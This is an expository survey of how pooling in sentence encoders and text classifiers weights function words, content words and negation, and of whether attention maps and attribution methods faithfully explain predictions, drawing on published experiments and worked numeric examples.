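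A word that is useless for one task may also matter for another. An encoder with attention pooling beat one with mean pooling on the inference task (82.5% to 78.2%) but did slightly worse on average across the other tasks (82.1% to 83.1%). Conneau and colleagues suspect that the attention model had learned to focus on the parts of a sentence that help with inference and neglected parts that other tasks need.

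All these encoders mix context before pooling, so removing a word with a small share may still have a large effect. *Baseline Needs More Love* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) tested a model that applies max pooling directly to the word vectors, without mixing context first. In that model, as in the basic PointNet, removing a word with a share of zero has no effect.

After they trained this model to sort Yahoo questions by topic, most of the numbers in its word vectors were close to zero. They concluded that the model may depend on only a few key words in the whole vocabulary. They also listed the five words with the largest values in each of seven dimensions, and all are content words, such as "antimatter" and "volcanic". The model classified 72.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 70.8% for an LSTM.

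The accuracy is good evidence that choosing a topic requires little grammar. The word vectors are weaker evidence about function words. These make up a tiny part of any vocabulary, so nearly all the values in the plot belong to content words, and the plot would look much the same whether or not "the" had large values.

### Do sentence encoders favour informative words?

Kurita and colleagues asked whether an encoder gives more weight to words that carry more information. They compared three language models (BERT, RoBERTa and MPNet) with nine sentence encoders made from them by contrastive training, which moves the vectors of similar sentences closer together and those of dissimilar sentences further apart. They calculated each word's weight with integrated gradients, so the weight includes the word's influence at every position. Their results are therefore more relevant to a word's effect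 than a map of the pooling step would be.

They measured how informative a word is by its information gain, which is the difference it makes to the frequencies of the words around it:

KL(w) = Σ P(v | w) × log( P(v | w) / P(v) )

The sum runs over every word v in the vocabulary. P(v) is the frequency of v in the whole collection, and P(v | w) is its frequency in sentences that contain w. Suppose, to simplify, that words are either musical or not, and that musical words make up 5% of all text. If they make up 40% of the words in sentences with "guitar", the information gain of "guitar" is 0.4 × log(8) + 0.6 × log(0.63), or about 0.56 with natural logarithms. If they make up 5.5% of the words in sentences with "the", the information gain of "the" is only about 0.0003.

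Kurita and colleagues then fitted a straight line that predicts a word's weight from its information gain. The table gives R², the percentage of variation in the weights that this line accounts for, for 3,000 sentences from a similarity benchmark. It also includes their results with SHAP.

| Language model and pooling | Encoder made from it | Integrated gradients, before and after | SHAP, before and after |
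|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, marker | Unsupervised SimCSE | 0.0 → 32.4 | 0.0 → 1.2 |
| BERT, mean | Sentence-BERT | 24.4 → 22.9 | 0.5 → 10.7 |
| RoBERTa, marker | Unsupervised SimCSE | 2.0 → 29.7 | 1.3 → 11.2 |
| RoBERTa, mean | Sentence-BERT method | 4.2 → 31.4 | 0.0 → 14.4 |
| MPNet, mean | all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.6 → 21.6 | 0.7 → 30.8 |

With integrated gradients, R² rises sharply after contrastive training in four of the five rows. The exception is mean-pooled BERT, which already favoured informative words. Its R² falls slightly, but the slope of the line doubles, so the gap in weight between informative and uninformative words grows. Both BERT rows start from the same network, but before contrastive training R² is 0.0 when the sentence vector is the marker's vector and 24.4 when it is the mean. Some of the rise from 0.0 to 32.4 may therefore reflect how poorly the marker's vector represents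 a sentence before this training.

The results with SHAP are much less consistent. SHAP replaces various combinations of words with a mask token and measures how the output changes, so it comes closer to deleting words. With this method, Kurita and colleagues found almost no relation between weight and information gain for unsupervised SimCSE built on BERT. They put the SHAP results in an appendix because other researchers have called the method unreliable. They describe the trends as similar, which is fair for most of the encoders trained with labelled data but not for unsupervised SimCSE.

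Information gain may not be the best explanation either. A simpler measure, the negative logarithm of a word's frequency, did better for the same SimCSE encoder, with an R² of 37.9, though it still left about 60% of the variation unexplained. The data therefore support the claim that common words, including most function words, receive less weight, but they do not establish that information gain is the cause.

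Contrastive training did not affect all function words equally. Kurita and colleagues plotted the weights of words in three short sentences, including "a man with a hard hat is dancing". Training raised the weight of nouns such as "hat" and lowered the weight of "is" and the full stop. The weight of "with" hardly changed, although its information gain is very small. They suggest studying part of speech in future work, because neither of their measures accounts for it.

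### Why contrastive training should have this effect

If a training sentence contains "guitar", a similar sentence will probably contain words that often occur with "guitar", while a random sentence will contain words at their usual frequencies. The encoder has to tell these two sentences apart, and "guitar" helps to the extent that these word frequencies differ. This difference is the information gain. The word "the" leaves the frequencies almost unchanged, so it helps very little.

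Kurita and colleagues turned this argument into a proof for a simplified encoder with mean pooling and no context mixing. The probability that two sentences match depends on the dot product of their vectors, which splits into terms for pairs of words. The researchers replaced this probability with a lower bound built from the probabilities for each pair. Training on this bound is then equivalent to training word2vec, an older method that learns word vectors from which words occur together. Earlier work on word2vec found that half the squared length of a word's vector is approximately its information gain.

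In the example above, the vector for "guitar" would be about 47 times as long as the vector for "the". Under mean pooling, a longer vector can move the average further, so informative words would dominate the sentence vector without explicit weights.

The proof applies to the lower bound, not to the training objective itself, and it uses the dot product, whereas most encoders use the cosine. It also leaves out context mixing, so it can't predict what a Transformer will store at the position of "the". Still, it offers a plausible reason for the low weight of common words, and the experimental results are consistent with it, at least when the weights are computed with integrated gradients.

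### Totals for parts of speech

Tehenan and colleagues measured how much each part of speech contributed to the pooled vector in all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small mean-pooled encoder. They used 20,000 sentences from the Brown corpus, a collection of American English texts. They split the token vectors into 64 atoms and calculated each atom's share of the pooled vector. They then divided that share among the parts of speech according to how often tokens of each kind activated the atom, and added up the results for each part of speech. Nouns, verbs and proper nouns had the largest totals. Punctuation had a far smaller total, and many other classes had less than 5% each.

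The paper describes no correction for the number of tokens in each class. If a text has 25 nouns and 10 determiners, and every token contributes equally, the nouns will have two and a half times the total of the determiners. Only the average per token would show whether a determiner or preposition contributes less than a noun. The finding that punctuation contributes a small share is more convincing, because punctuation marks are common and their number should have raised the total.

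The same calculation for grammatical roles gave the largest totals to subjects, objects and the root (the word at the top of the dependency tree). This result is less certain because, in the published training runs for this encoder, the atoms predicted a token's part of speech with an F1 of up to 0.87, but its grammatical role with an F1 of at most 0.44.

### Words that a model can do without

Deleting words is a more direct test of whether a model needs them. In *Assessing Word Importance Using Models Trained for Semantic Tasks*, Javorský, Bojar and Yvon (2023) studied two mean-pooled models, one for natural language inference and one for deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases. For each model, they trained another network to mask as many words as possible while keeping the prediction nearly the same. A word's score is the estimated probability that it has to stay, rescaled so that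 the scores in each sentence range from 0 to 1.

They then compared each word's score with the score of the word it depends on grammatically. A negative number in the table means the dependent word scored lower on average, over thousands of sentences.

| Relation to the other word | Inference model | Paraphrase model |
|---|---|---|
| Copula, such as "is" in "Bill is honest" | −0.74 | −0.74 |
| Preposition or possessive ending | −0.55 | −0.54 |
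| Auxiliary, such as "has" in "has died" | −0.51 | −0.67 |
| Conjunction, such as "and" | −0.48 | −0.74 |
| Determiner | −0.45 | −0.55 |
| Punctuation | −0.53 | +0.24 |
| Object | +0.25 | +0.12 |

In both models, determiners, prepositions, auxiliaries, copulas and conjunctions scored well below the words they belong to. Javorský and colleagues had listed higher scores for content words as a property they wanted from their method, but nothing in the masking network's training favours content words, so the result is not an artefact of that training.

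Pronouns, which linguists usually count as function words, were an exception and scored among the highest classes, along with nouns and verbs. Punctuation also mattered to the paraphrase model, but not to the inference model. Javorský and colleagues trace this to the paraphrase data, where some items contain two sentences and count as paraphrases only if the other item also has two. This makes a full stop useful evidence in that dataset, even though it adds little to the meaning.

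Scores also varied widely around these averages. For determiners, the standard deviation is 0.38 in both models, so some determiners scored about as high as their nouns. The same word's score could vary between sentences by about 0.5 in the paraphrase model and by nearly the full range in the inference model. Most words were therefore dispensable in some contexts but not in others.

Words higher in the dependency tree had higher scores too. In the inference model, the average fell from 0.52 at the top level to 0.23 at the third. This is partly the same result, because the annotation scheme places function words at the ends of branches. The scheme may also help explain why Tehenan and colleagues found such a large contribution from the root.

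Javorský and colleagues tested the inference model's scores by using them to delete words from the paraphrase data. The paraphrase model was 85.1% accurate on complete sentences, where guessing would give 50%. Removing the lowest-scoring 30% of words from both sentences lowered its accuracy by 2.5 points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 15.1 points. With half of the words removed, its accuracy was still 78.0%, compared with 59.7% after random removal.

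This is the best evidence here that low-scoring words, many of them function words, have little effect on the answer and that two different tasks rarely need them. But an average over the whole dataset would barely change if a small word decided the answer in only a few sentence pairs. Negation also has no separate score, because the annotation scheme usually groups "not" with other adverbial modifiers, such as "often". The average for that whole group is −0.01 in both models, which means that these words together scored about as high as the words they modify.

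### When function words get the weight

Some learned pooling methods seem to favour function words instead. Mantri and colleagues plotted the weights of two such methods on a frozen BERT, training only the pooling step and a classifier. AdaPool, which Brothers introduced in 2025, scores each token independently. GLOT, which Mantri and colleagues developed, links tokens with similar vectors into a graph, passes information along the links, and then applies attention pooling.

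Mantri and colleagues compare the token weights from AdaPool and GLOT on two sentences. For "A person is riding a horse", AdaPool put a large weight on "a", while GLOT favoured "riding" and "horse". For a question about the human genome, AdaPool favoured "What", while GLOT favoured "genome" and "individuals". They suggest that AdaPool overfits to common patterns and say that GLOT identifies the words that matter for the meaning.

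AdaPool's accuracy suggests that these weights are not a mistake. On Quora Question Pairs, where a model decides whether two questions ask the same thing, its F1 with BERT was 40.2, compared with 29.0 for mean pooling. It also beat mean pooling on most of the other language tasks tested. The question word can help with the Quora pairs because "What" and "Why" often begin different questions about the same subject. The position of "a" may be useful mostly because it holds information from neighbouring tokens, given what Brunner and colleagues found about determiners in BERT.

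GLOT did better still, with an F1 of 62.2, but its weights are similarly hard to interpret. Its graph passes information between tokens once more before GLOT applies the weights, so the vector at "genome" may include information from "What". The low weight on "What" means that GLOT takes little from that position, but the word may still affect the result through other tokens. Mantri and colleagues did not test this by deleting the words, and two sentences are too few to establish a general preference in either method.

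*LLM-Microscope* (2025) reports that generative language models perform worse when punctuation and stop words are removed from their context. Stop words are very common words, mostly function words, that text-processing systems often discard. The result contradicts the idea that these words have no effect, but it need not mean that their meanings matter. If a model stores information about the surrounding text at these positions, deleting them would remove that information too. Text without articles and commas is also unlike most of what such a model was trained on, which could itself lower performance.

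The deletions by Javorský and colleagues seem to suggest the opposite, but their experiment deleted only the words that a trained network scored as dispensable in each sentence. It kept a determiner or full stop if it had a high score, whereas the other experiment removed every word on a fixed list without exception.

### Negation

Giving "the" a small weight saves space in the vector for more useful words, but doing the same to "not" is usually an error, because two sentences that differ only in this word have opposite meanings. For example, one inference benchmark used by Conneau and colleagues pairs "A man is typing on a machine used for stenography" with "The man isn't operating a stenograph". The correct label is contradiction, mainly because of the negation.

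A token's small share of the pooled vector can be harmless in a classifier but a serious problem in a search engine that uses cosine similarity. Suppose that adding "not" to a sentence moves its pooled vector at a right angle to its original direction, by 5% of its original length. The cosine between the sentence and its negation is then 0.999, so the search engine would treat them as near duplicates. Even a movement of 30% would leave a cosine of 0.96. A trained classifier could still give the right answer in both cases if it relied on the direction in which "not" moved the vector.

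Contrastive training can produce this error for the same reason that it reduces the weight of "the". In the simplified setting that Kurita and colleagues analysed, each sentence is matched with itself and contrasted with a random sentence. Unsupervised SimCSE trains in much the same way. A random sentence is nearly always about a different topic, so the encoder can tell the two apart by their nouns and verbs, and encoding a negation would help very little.

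Supervised training often includes harder examples from natural language inference data, such as contradictions that share most of their words. "Not" can be the only useful difference between two such sentences. Kurita and colleagues leave this case to future work. In their experiments, supervised and unsupervised SimCSE had nearly the same R² with integrated gradients (30.8 and 32.4 on BERT). But this is weak evidence about negation, because one word hardly affects a line fitted to the whole vocabulary.

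Giving "not" more weight would not always solve the problem. Shen and colleagues used the phrases "not really good" and "really not good", which express different degrees of dislike with the same words. A model that pools plain word vectors by mean or maximum gives both phrases the same representation, however much weight it gives "not". To distinguish them, a model also has to preserve which word "not" applies to.

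Their solution was to average the vectors in each short window of neighbouring words and then take the maximum over the windows, which adds no trained parameters. In classifying Yelp reviews as positive or negative, max pooling over single words was 93.3% accurate, an LSTM 94.7% and windows 95.8%. The windows improved accuracy by less than one point in sorting questions by topic, as one would expect if topics depend little on word order. But in predicting the number of stars, plain averaging beat the LSTM by 60.7% to 58.2%, although windows were again better than either, at 63.8%.

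Mantri and colleagues tested a similar problem in current models. They hid a short phrase with a logical dependency, such as one containing "not" and "keys", in a sequence of random words. They kept the language models frozen and tested whether a classifier could interpret the phrase from the pooled vector. The table gives the classifier's accuracy when 20% and 90% of the words were random. Random guessing would be right half the time.

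| Pooling | BERT, 20% | BERT, 90% | Mistral-7B, 20% | Mistral-7B, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 68.0% | 53.4% | 93.0% | 63.8% |
| Max | 57.4% | 50.4% | 60.8% | 55.6% |
| AdaPool | 91.4% | 61.6% | 92.2% | 78.4% |
| GLOT | 97.2% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 97.2% |

GLOT received the same token vectors as the other methods, so these vectors still contained what the classifier needed. Mean and max pooling lost most of it, especially when there were many random words. AdaPool, which learns a separate weight for each token, did better but also became much less accurate as the number of random words grew. Natural sentences may be easier than these artificial ones because the encoder can mix the negation into the vector of the word it modifies before pooling. The test also used a classifier trained for this one purpose, while a system that compares sentences by cosine similarity has no such classifier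 to recover a weak trace of "not".

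## Does a large share mean a large effect on the output?

A word can have a large share and hardly affect the output, mainly because the readout may give the dimensions very unequal weights, or because another word may supply nearly the same values if the first is removed. A word with a small share, such as "not", may still determine a classifier's answer.

### Adding a readout to the example

In the three-word example, max pooling produced the vector (0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.9). "Founder" supplied the first three values, or 75% of the dimensions, and "the" supplied the fourth. Suppose that the readout multiplies these values by the weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 2 and adds up the results:

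score = 0.08 + 0.07 + 0.06 + 1.80 = 2.01

"The" supplies 1.80 of this score, or 89.6%, although it has only 25% of the dimensions. Deleting one word at a time shows how much the score depends on each. The scores in the table are calculated as if the vectors of the remaining words stayed the same.

| Deleted word | Pooled vector | Score | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.9) | 2.01 | – |
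| the | (0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4) | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| founder | (0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.9) | 1.96 | 0.05 |
| Galleon | (0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.9) | 2.01 | 0 |

Deleting "founder" lowers the score by only 2.5%, because "galleon" replaces it in three dimensions with values almost as high, and the readout gives those dimensions little weight.

The fall can also be calculated from the original vectors. In each dimension that a word wins, the runner-up margin is the highest value minus the second-highest. The effect of deleting the word is then:

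fall in score = Σ weight(k) × margin(k)

The sum runs over the dimensions k in which the word has the largest value. For "the", it is 2 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 1.00. This is less than the 1.80 that "the" contributes, because deleting "the" leaves the 0.4 from "Galleon" in the fourth dimension. Weighting a map by the readout therefore brings it closer to the effect of deletion, but still overstates the effect of words whose values are only slightly larger than the next largest.

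Deleting words one at a time can also hide the effect a word has when another word is missing. Deleting "Galleon" alone changes nothing, but once "the" is gone, deleting "Galleon" as well lowers the score from 1.01 to 0.41, because "founder" has only 0.1 in the fourth dimension.

If the model mixed context between words, removing a word would also change the other words' vectors, and the formula would give only the effect of leaving that word's position out of the pooling step. The formula also requires a linear readout. If a linear classifier has several classes, the weights to use are the chosen class's weights minus a rival's, because a dimension that raises both scores equally does not affect the choice.

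### Deliberate and accidental winners

Max pooling selects a value in every dimension, even when no word in the sentence is relevant to that dimension. *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg, 2018) studies the consequences in small networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. Each dimension of the pooled vector comes from a filter that scores every sequence of two, three or four words. Max pooling keeps each filter's highest score, and a linear layer uses these scores to classify the review.

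The researchers distinguish deliberate winners, which score high because the filter probably detects something useful in them, from accidental winners, which score low and win only because nothing else scored higher. To separate them, they set a threshold for each filter. They assigned the filter to the class for which the readout gives it the largest weight, ran the network on many texts, and recorded each winning score and whether the network predicted the filter's class. A threshold's purity is the proportion of winning scores at or above it for which the network predicted that class. For example, if 100 winning scores are at least 1.5 and the network predicted the filter's class in 80 of those texts, a threshold of 1.5 has a purity of 0.8. They used the lowest threshold with a purity of at least 0.75.

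Jacovi and colleagues then set every pooled value below its filter's threshold to zero. On short film reviews, this removed about 44% of the pooled values, yet accuracy rose slightly. One filter lost 99.99% of its values without harming the network's performance. Every filter has to select a phrase, even when none is relevant. In one positive product review, filters for the negative class selected phrases such as "looking and offers". A map that counts dimensions would count these selections the same as those above the threshold.

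Purity measures agreement with the prediction, not influence on it, so the thresholds alone are weak evidence of influence. Setting the values to zero is a more direct test, but overall accuracy can stay the same if some predictions become correct while others become wrong. The networks had only 10 or 50 filters of each kind, and Jacovi and colleagues note that with more filters, each one agrees less with the final decision. The 44% figure may therefore not apply to larger networks.

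Their filters also show how a word with no share can have a large effect. In a network for product reviews, one filter gives "is extremely useful" a score of 9.5 but "is not useful" only 2.86, because "not" contributes −3.4. That puts "is not useful" below the filter's threshold. If another phrase has the highest score in that dimension, a contribution map gives "not" no share, even though it kept "is not useful" from being selected.

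### Is the highest value the most important one?

Madasu and Rao (2019), in *Sequential Learning of Convolutional Features for Effective Text Classification*, tested a convolutional classifier that takes the second-highest, third-highest or a lower value in each dimension instead of the maximum. Accuracy varied without a clear pattern, and they concluded that a value's size has no apparent connection with its importance for the task. But a network trained to use second-highest values could learn to put useful information in them, so good accuracy in that network would not show that the maxima in an ordinary one are unimportant.

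Accidental winners are easier to see in three-dimensional objects. In *Fast and Simple Explainability for Point Cloud Networks*, Levi and Gilboa (2024) coloured the points that supply at least one maximum, called critical points, on several objects. These points mostly highlight prominent regions, but elsewhere the selection "appears nearly random", probably because neighbouring points on a plain surface have similar vectors, so tiny differences determine which one supplies the maximum.

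Levi and Gilboa also removed between 10% and 90% of the points, starting with those a method ranked most important. They summarised the accuracy over 2,468 objects in one number, which should be low if the method finds the points that matter. For PointNet, removing points at random gave 68.7, and removing critical points first gave 64.1, which is only slightly better. Their own measure, the sum of the absolute values in a point's vector before pooling, gave 39.2. This measure can rank a point highly even if a neighbour has a slightly larger value in every dimension.

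The critical points did poorly partly because of how the test used them. It only distinguished critical points from the rest, so once all the critical points were removed, the remaining order was random. Counting dimensions would rank the critical points but leave all the others tied at zero. The success of vector size may not carry over to text, because a token's vector can be large for other reasons, such as an offset common to all tokens.

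### Do attention weights explain a prediction?

Researchers have often presented the weights from attention pooling as an explanation of the model's prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if the weights do explain the prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. They tested both conditions on text classification, question answering and natural language inference, mainly using models with a bidirectional LSTM below the attention layer.

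"Attention is not Explanation" compared attention weights with gradients and with the effect of removing each word, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The average correlation with gradients was about 0.35 for sentences from film reviews, and 0.07 and 0.21 for the two classes of newsgroup posts, baseball and hockey. The correlations with word removal were similar or lower. When the encoder processed each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.6 for the film reviews and above 0.7 for the newsgroup posts, so much of the disagreement appeared only when the encoder mixed information between words.

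Kendall's tau probably exaggerated the disagreement, because it counts every pair of words equally, and most words in a long text have tiny weights whose order is mostly noise. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020) used Pearson correlation instead, which depends more on the large weights. For the paper's own LSTM, the correlation between weights and gradients was 0.72 on the newsgroup posts.

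To test the second condition, Jain and Wallace kept the token vectors fixed and changed only the weights. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times, and also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but barely changed the prediction. In one negative film review, the original map highlights "waste", while the alternative highlights "was". The network's output was 0.01 with both sets of weights, and shuffling changed it by a median of 0.006. Jain and Wallace found similar results in many of their tasks and concluded that standard attention weights do not provide meaningful explanations.

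### How many positions can a model lose?

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested only whether attention weights identify important positions in the layer being pooled, which is a lower standard than identifying important input words. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to one, and reran only the readout. Without the rescaling, the pooled vector would have been unusually short, and the readout might have responded to its length instead of to the missing information.

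The tested classifiers sorted questions from Yahoo and reviews from IMDb, Amazon and Yelp into five or ten classes. Some applied attention to all words at once. Others first combined the words of each sentence and then applied attention to the sentences.

Removing the position with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But in the recurrent models that pooled over sentences, removing the highest-weighted sentence left the predicted class unchanged in about 86% to 91% of texts, depending on the dataset. This is partly because several sentences in a text may each reveal its topic, as in a question about sport, so the model can still predict the class without any one of them.

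Serrano and Smith therefore removed positions one at a time, highest attention weight first, until the predicted class changed. They compared this order with a ranking by gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each weight. In 10 of the 16 models with context mixing, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking in more than half of the texts. In all 16, it needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

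Models that pooled over all words often kept their answer until a large fraction of the positions were removed, especially if they had a recurrent encoder. With a convolutional encoder, which mixes only neighbouring words, the answer changed after far fewer removals. With no encoder, it changed after fewer still, and attention was generally at least as good a guide as gradients to which positions mattered. A recurrent encoder seems to spread the evidence from a few words over many positions, so no small set of dark positions accounts for the answer. Removing the encoder made the maps more useful but lowered accuracy, for example from 75.5% to 72.3% on the Yahoo questions.

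### The case for attention weights

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace that a trained component calculates the attention weights, so a researcher who replaces the weights by hand is no longer testing the trained model. They also argued that attention provides one possible explanation, not the only one. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens, and the classifier reduces them to a single number, so it is no surprise that many sets of weights give the same result.

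They proposed four tests. The simplest was to train the network with equal weights for all tokens. On two collections of news texts, the F1 score fell only slightly, from 96.4 to 96.0 and from 94.2 to 93.4. They excluded these datasets because attention that a model does not need cannot explain much about its answers. On diabetes diagnosis from hospital records, the score fell from 77.5 to 70.6, so attention clearly helped.

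They also trained eight networks that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random choices. For short film reviews, the attention weights were similar across seeds. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied so much that the alternative weights found by Jain and Wallace looked less remarkable.

In another test, they gave fixed attention weights to a simple model that processes each word separately. If the weights identify useful words, they should help this model too. The table shows the model's F1 score with weights from four sources.

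| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 40.4 | 87.3 | 81.2 | 86.3 |
| Learned by the simple model | 69.9 | 92.0 | 81.7 | 88.8 |
| Taken from the LSTM | 75.3 | 93.1 | 82.4 | 90.5 |
| Taken from the adversary | 50.3 | 93.2 | 59.2 | 70.0 |

The simple model performed better with the LSTM's weights than with equal weights or weights it learned itself, so the LSTM's weights contain information about which words matter for the task. The test measures how useful the weights are to a different model, so it does not establish that the LSTM itself depended on those words.

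For the fourth test, shown in the last row, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete network, the adversary, to imitate the original model's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible from the original's. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights with no overlap. On all four datasets, an adversary reached a divergence above 0.4 while its F1 score stayed close to the original's. Two properly trained networks can therefore give nearly the same answers with very different attention maps. However, the differences were smaller than those Jain and Wallace found by changing the weights of each text separately, and the adversary's weights were usually a poor guide for the simple model.

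Wiegreffe and Pinter accept Jain and Wallace's finding that attention weights correlate weakly with other measures, and they confirm that alternative weights exist for some tasks. The two papers mainly disagree about what an explanation has to do. If it only has to give a plausible account of the answer, attention weights may be enough. A claim about what the network actually uses has to be faithful, and the experiments support Jain and Wallace's caution about basing such claims on attention weights.

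### Nearly identical token vectors

Mohankumar and colleagues identified one reason the weights can change so freely. The more similar the token vectors are, the less the weights affect the pooled vector. If all the token vectors were identical, any set of weights would give the same pooled vector.

Swapping the weights of two tokens changes the pooled value in each dimension by the difference between the weights times the difference between the tokens' values in that dimension. In the earlier attention example, "the" and "founder" have weights of 0.5 and 0.3, and their values in the fourth dimension are 0.9 and 0.1. Swapping the weights therefore changes the pooled value in that dimension by 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If context mixing had brought the two values to 0.50 and 0.45, the swap would change it by only 0.01, although the attention map would change just as much.

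The researchers measured how similar the token vectors were by conicity, the average cosine between each token vector and the mean of all the vectors in the text. In ordinary LSTMs, conicity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across datasets, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors with random directions. On several datasets, shuffling the attention weights changed the output little. In Yelp reviews, the LSTMs gave 28.6% of the attention to punctuation, which made up 11.0% of the tokens.

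Mohankumar and colleagues then trained a version of the LSTM with a penalty for high conicity. On Yelp, punctuation received only 3.1% of the attention, the correlation between attention and gradients rose from 0.55 to 0.79, and accuracy barely changed (95.4% instead of 95.6%). Shuffling the attention weights now changed the output much more. But accuracy on questions about CNN articles fell from 63.1% to 58.2%, and on natural language inference the correlation with gradients fell slightly. A map from the modified network explains only that network, not an ordinary LSTM trained on the same data.

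Annotators preferred the modified network's heat maps in 72.3% of the Yelp examples. Such preferences measure whether an explanation seems plausible, not whether it is faithful, because people cannot observe which words the network used.

### The same weights with different answers

A readout can also use similar attention in different ways. Ghaeini, Fern and Tadepalli (2018), in *Interpreting Recurrent and Attention-Based Neural Models*, paired "A kid is playing in the garden" with three other sentences. The network correctly labelled one pair a contradiction, one an entailment and one neutral, but its three attention maps were similar. Maps of how strongly the decision responded to each attention value were clearly different. For the contradiction, the map highlighted the link between "is playing" and "taking a nap". This evidence comes from only a handful of examples.

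*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports a similar result for a language model told not to use a particular word. In cases where the model was very likely to use the word, its average attention to the word's mention in the instruction was 0.011 when it used the word and 0.012 when it avoided it. Its attention to "Do not" was 0.006 either way. The paper cautions that attention weights show how information is routed but do not directly show how it is used.

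Other researchers still use attention as an explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) follows Wiegreffe and Pinter in treating attention weights as a partial view of how a model works. It applies the weights to sentences in legal cases and checks whether the predicted statutes change when it removes the highest-weighted sentences. This test is better evidence than the weights alone that attention helps explain the predictions, provided that removing random sentences changes them less.

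*Order in the Court* (2021) lists several attempts to improve attention as an explanation, such as training it to concentrate on fewer words. It also cites Bastings and Filippova, who asked the more basic question of why researchers try to make attention faithful when other methods already measure the importance of input words. This is a strong objection if the goal is only to explain a prediction, but attention weights are still useful for studying the pooling step itself.

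### Four tests of faithfulness

A faithful explanation reflects what determined the model's output. Researchers rarely know this in advance, so they test explanations indirectly, and each test has a weakness.

Researchers can test a map by deleting the words it ranks highest and measuring how much the output changes. If the map is faithful, this should change the output more than deleting the same number of randomly chosen words. The main objection is that the remaining text may be unlike anything in the training data, so the model may respond to the strange input as well as to the missing words. In the filters that Jacovi and colleagues studied, the best scores from real reviews were on average 30% lower than those from artificial word combinations, so a deletion that puts two unrelated words side by side could also produce an unusual score. Erasing a position just before pooling avoids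 unnatural text, but it doesn't test the word's whole effect, because the word may still influence the output through other positions.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, removed the highest-ranked parts of images from both the training and the test data, then trained a new network, so the altered images were familiar to it. However, the new network may learn to use cues that the original did not use. If "son" and "father" both indicate a family relation, a network trained without "son" can use "father" and lose no accuracy, even if the original relied entirely on "son". The test therefore measures what information is left in the data. Training with equal attention weights, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did, has the same limit because the rest of the network can adapt.

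*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tests saliency methods by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones. If a map looks the same afterwards, it cannot depend on what the network learned. Passing this test does not show that a method is good, because a map could change completely with the weights and still highlight the wrong words.

In *"Will You Find These Shortcuts?"*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2022) inserted artificial tokens that determined the correct label into training texts, then checked whether each method ranked those tokens highest. Some popular methods did badly even with the simplest shortcuts. This test comes closest to having a known correct answer, as long as the researcher confirms that the network uses the shortcut. But a single inserted token is easier to find than evidence spread over several words, so a method that passes may still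 fail on ordinary text.

### A limit on what attributions can establish

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024) that even a method with attractive mathematical properties can fail completely at some tasks. Their main result concerns methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the change in output from a baseline, which may be one input or an average over many. It is linear if its attributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of its attributions for each model.

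The theorem also requires a rich enough class of possible models, such as neural networks that can represent many different piecewise linear functions. The question must be about the model's behavior near the given input, for example whether a small increase in one feature would raise the output. Under these conditions, no rule that answers the question from the attributions alone is guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

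Suppose a function has one input, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 2, and its output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual input. Completeness requires an attribution of 1, whether the function is rising, flat or falling near 2. The attribution therefore gives the total change in output from the baseline to the actual input, but not how the output would respond to a small change in that input.

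The theorem is a worst-case result, so integrated gradients and SHAP may still be useful for some trained networks. It also does not cover some methods, such as plain gradients, which are not complete and directly describe the effect of tiny changes to the input. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining a concrete question first and then testing the model on suitably changed inputs, which can be simpler and more reliable.

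This theorem does not cover a map that counts max-pooling dimensions, because the map's shares do not add up to a change in the output. Such a map is even more limited, because its counts leave out the readout and so cannot show whether a word raises the score, lowers it or has no effect.

### Checks for a contribution map

Five checks, listed roughly in order of increasing effort, can show whether a claim based on a contribution map is sound.

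1. **Untrained control.** Draw the same map for an untrained network with the same architecture and the same stored word vectors, as Conneau and colleagues did for InferSent, to see what training changed.
2. **Corpus-wide counts.** Calculate the average share per token for each group of words over a whole dataset, and compare it with an even split. Report correct and incorrect predictions separately, and include the shares of any tokens that the map leaves out.
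3. **Readout weighting.** Multiply each pooled value by its weight in the readout before adding up the contributions of each word. If the readout is not linear, use the gradient of the score in place of the weights, which gives an approximation for small changes. Keep the signs, because a word can win a dimension that lowers the score.
4. **Deletion with runner-up margins.** Use the margins to calculate the effect of leaving out each position, then delete the word from the text and measure the actual effect. A large difference between the two suggests that the word also acts through other positions, or that the shortened text is unnatural. Compare both results with the deletion of random words, and delete some words in pairs to find substitutes.
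5. **Repetition over training seeds.** Train the network several times with different random seeds and repeat the other checks. If a group's average share varies more between seeds than it differs from the control, the pattern may belong to a single training run.

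## What do token maps show in current language models?

Many current systems reuse the token vectors of a large language model instead of training a sentence encoder from scratch. Search engines turn these vectors into embeddings, and monitoring tools use them to detect properties such as deception. Researchers also colour the earlier text that led a model to write a particular passage, and a dark word means something different in each of these three uses.

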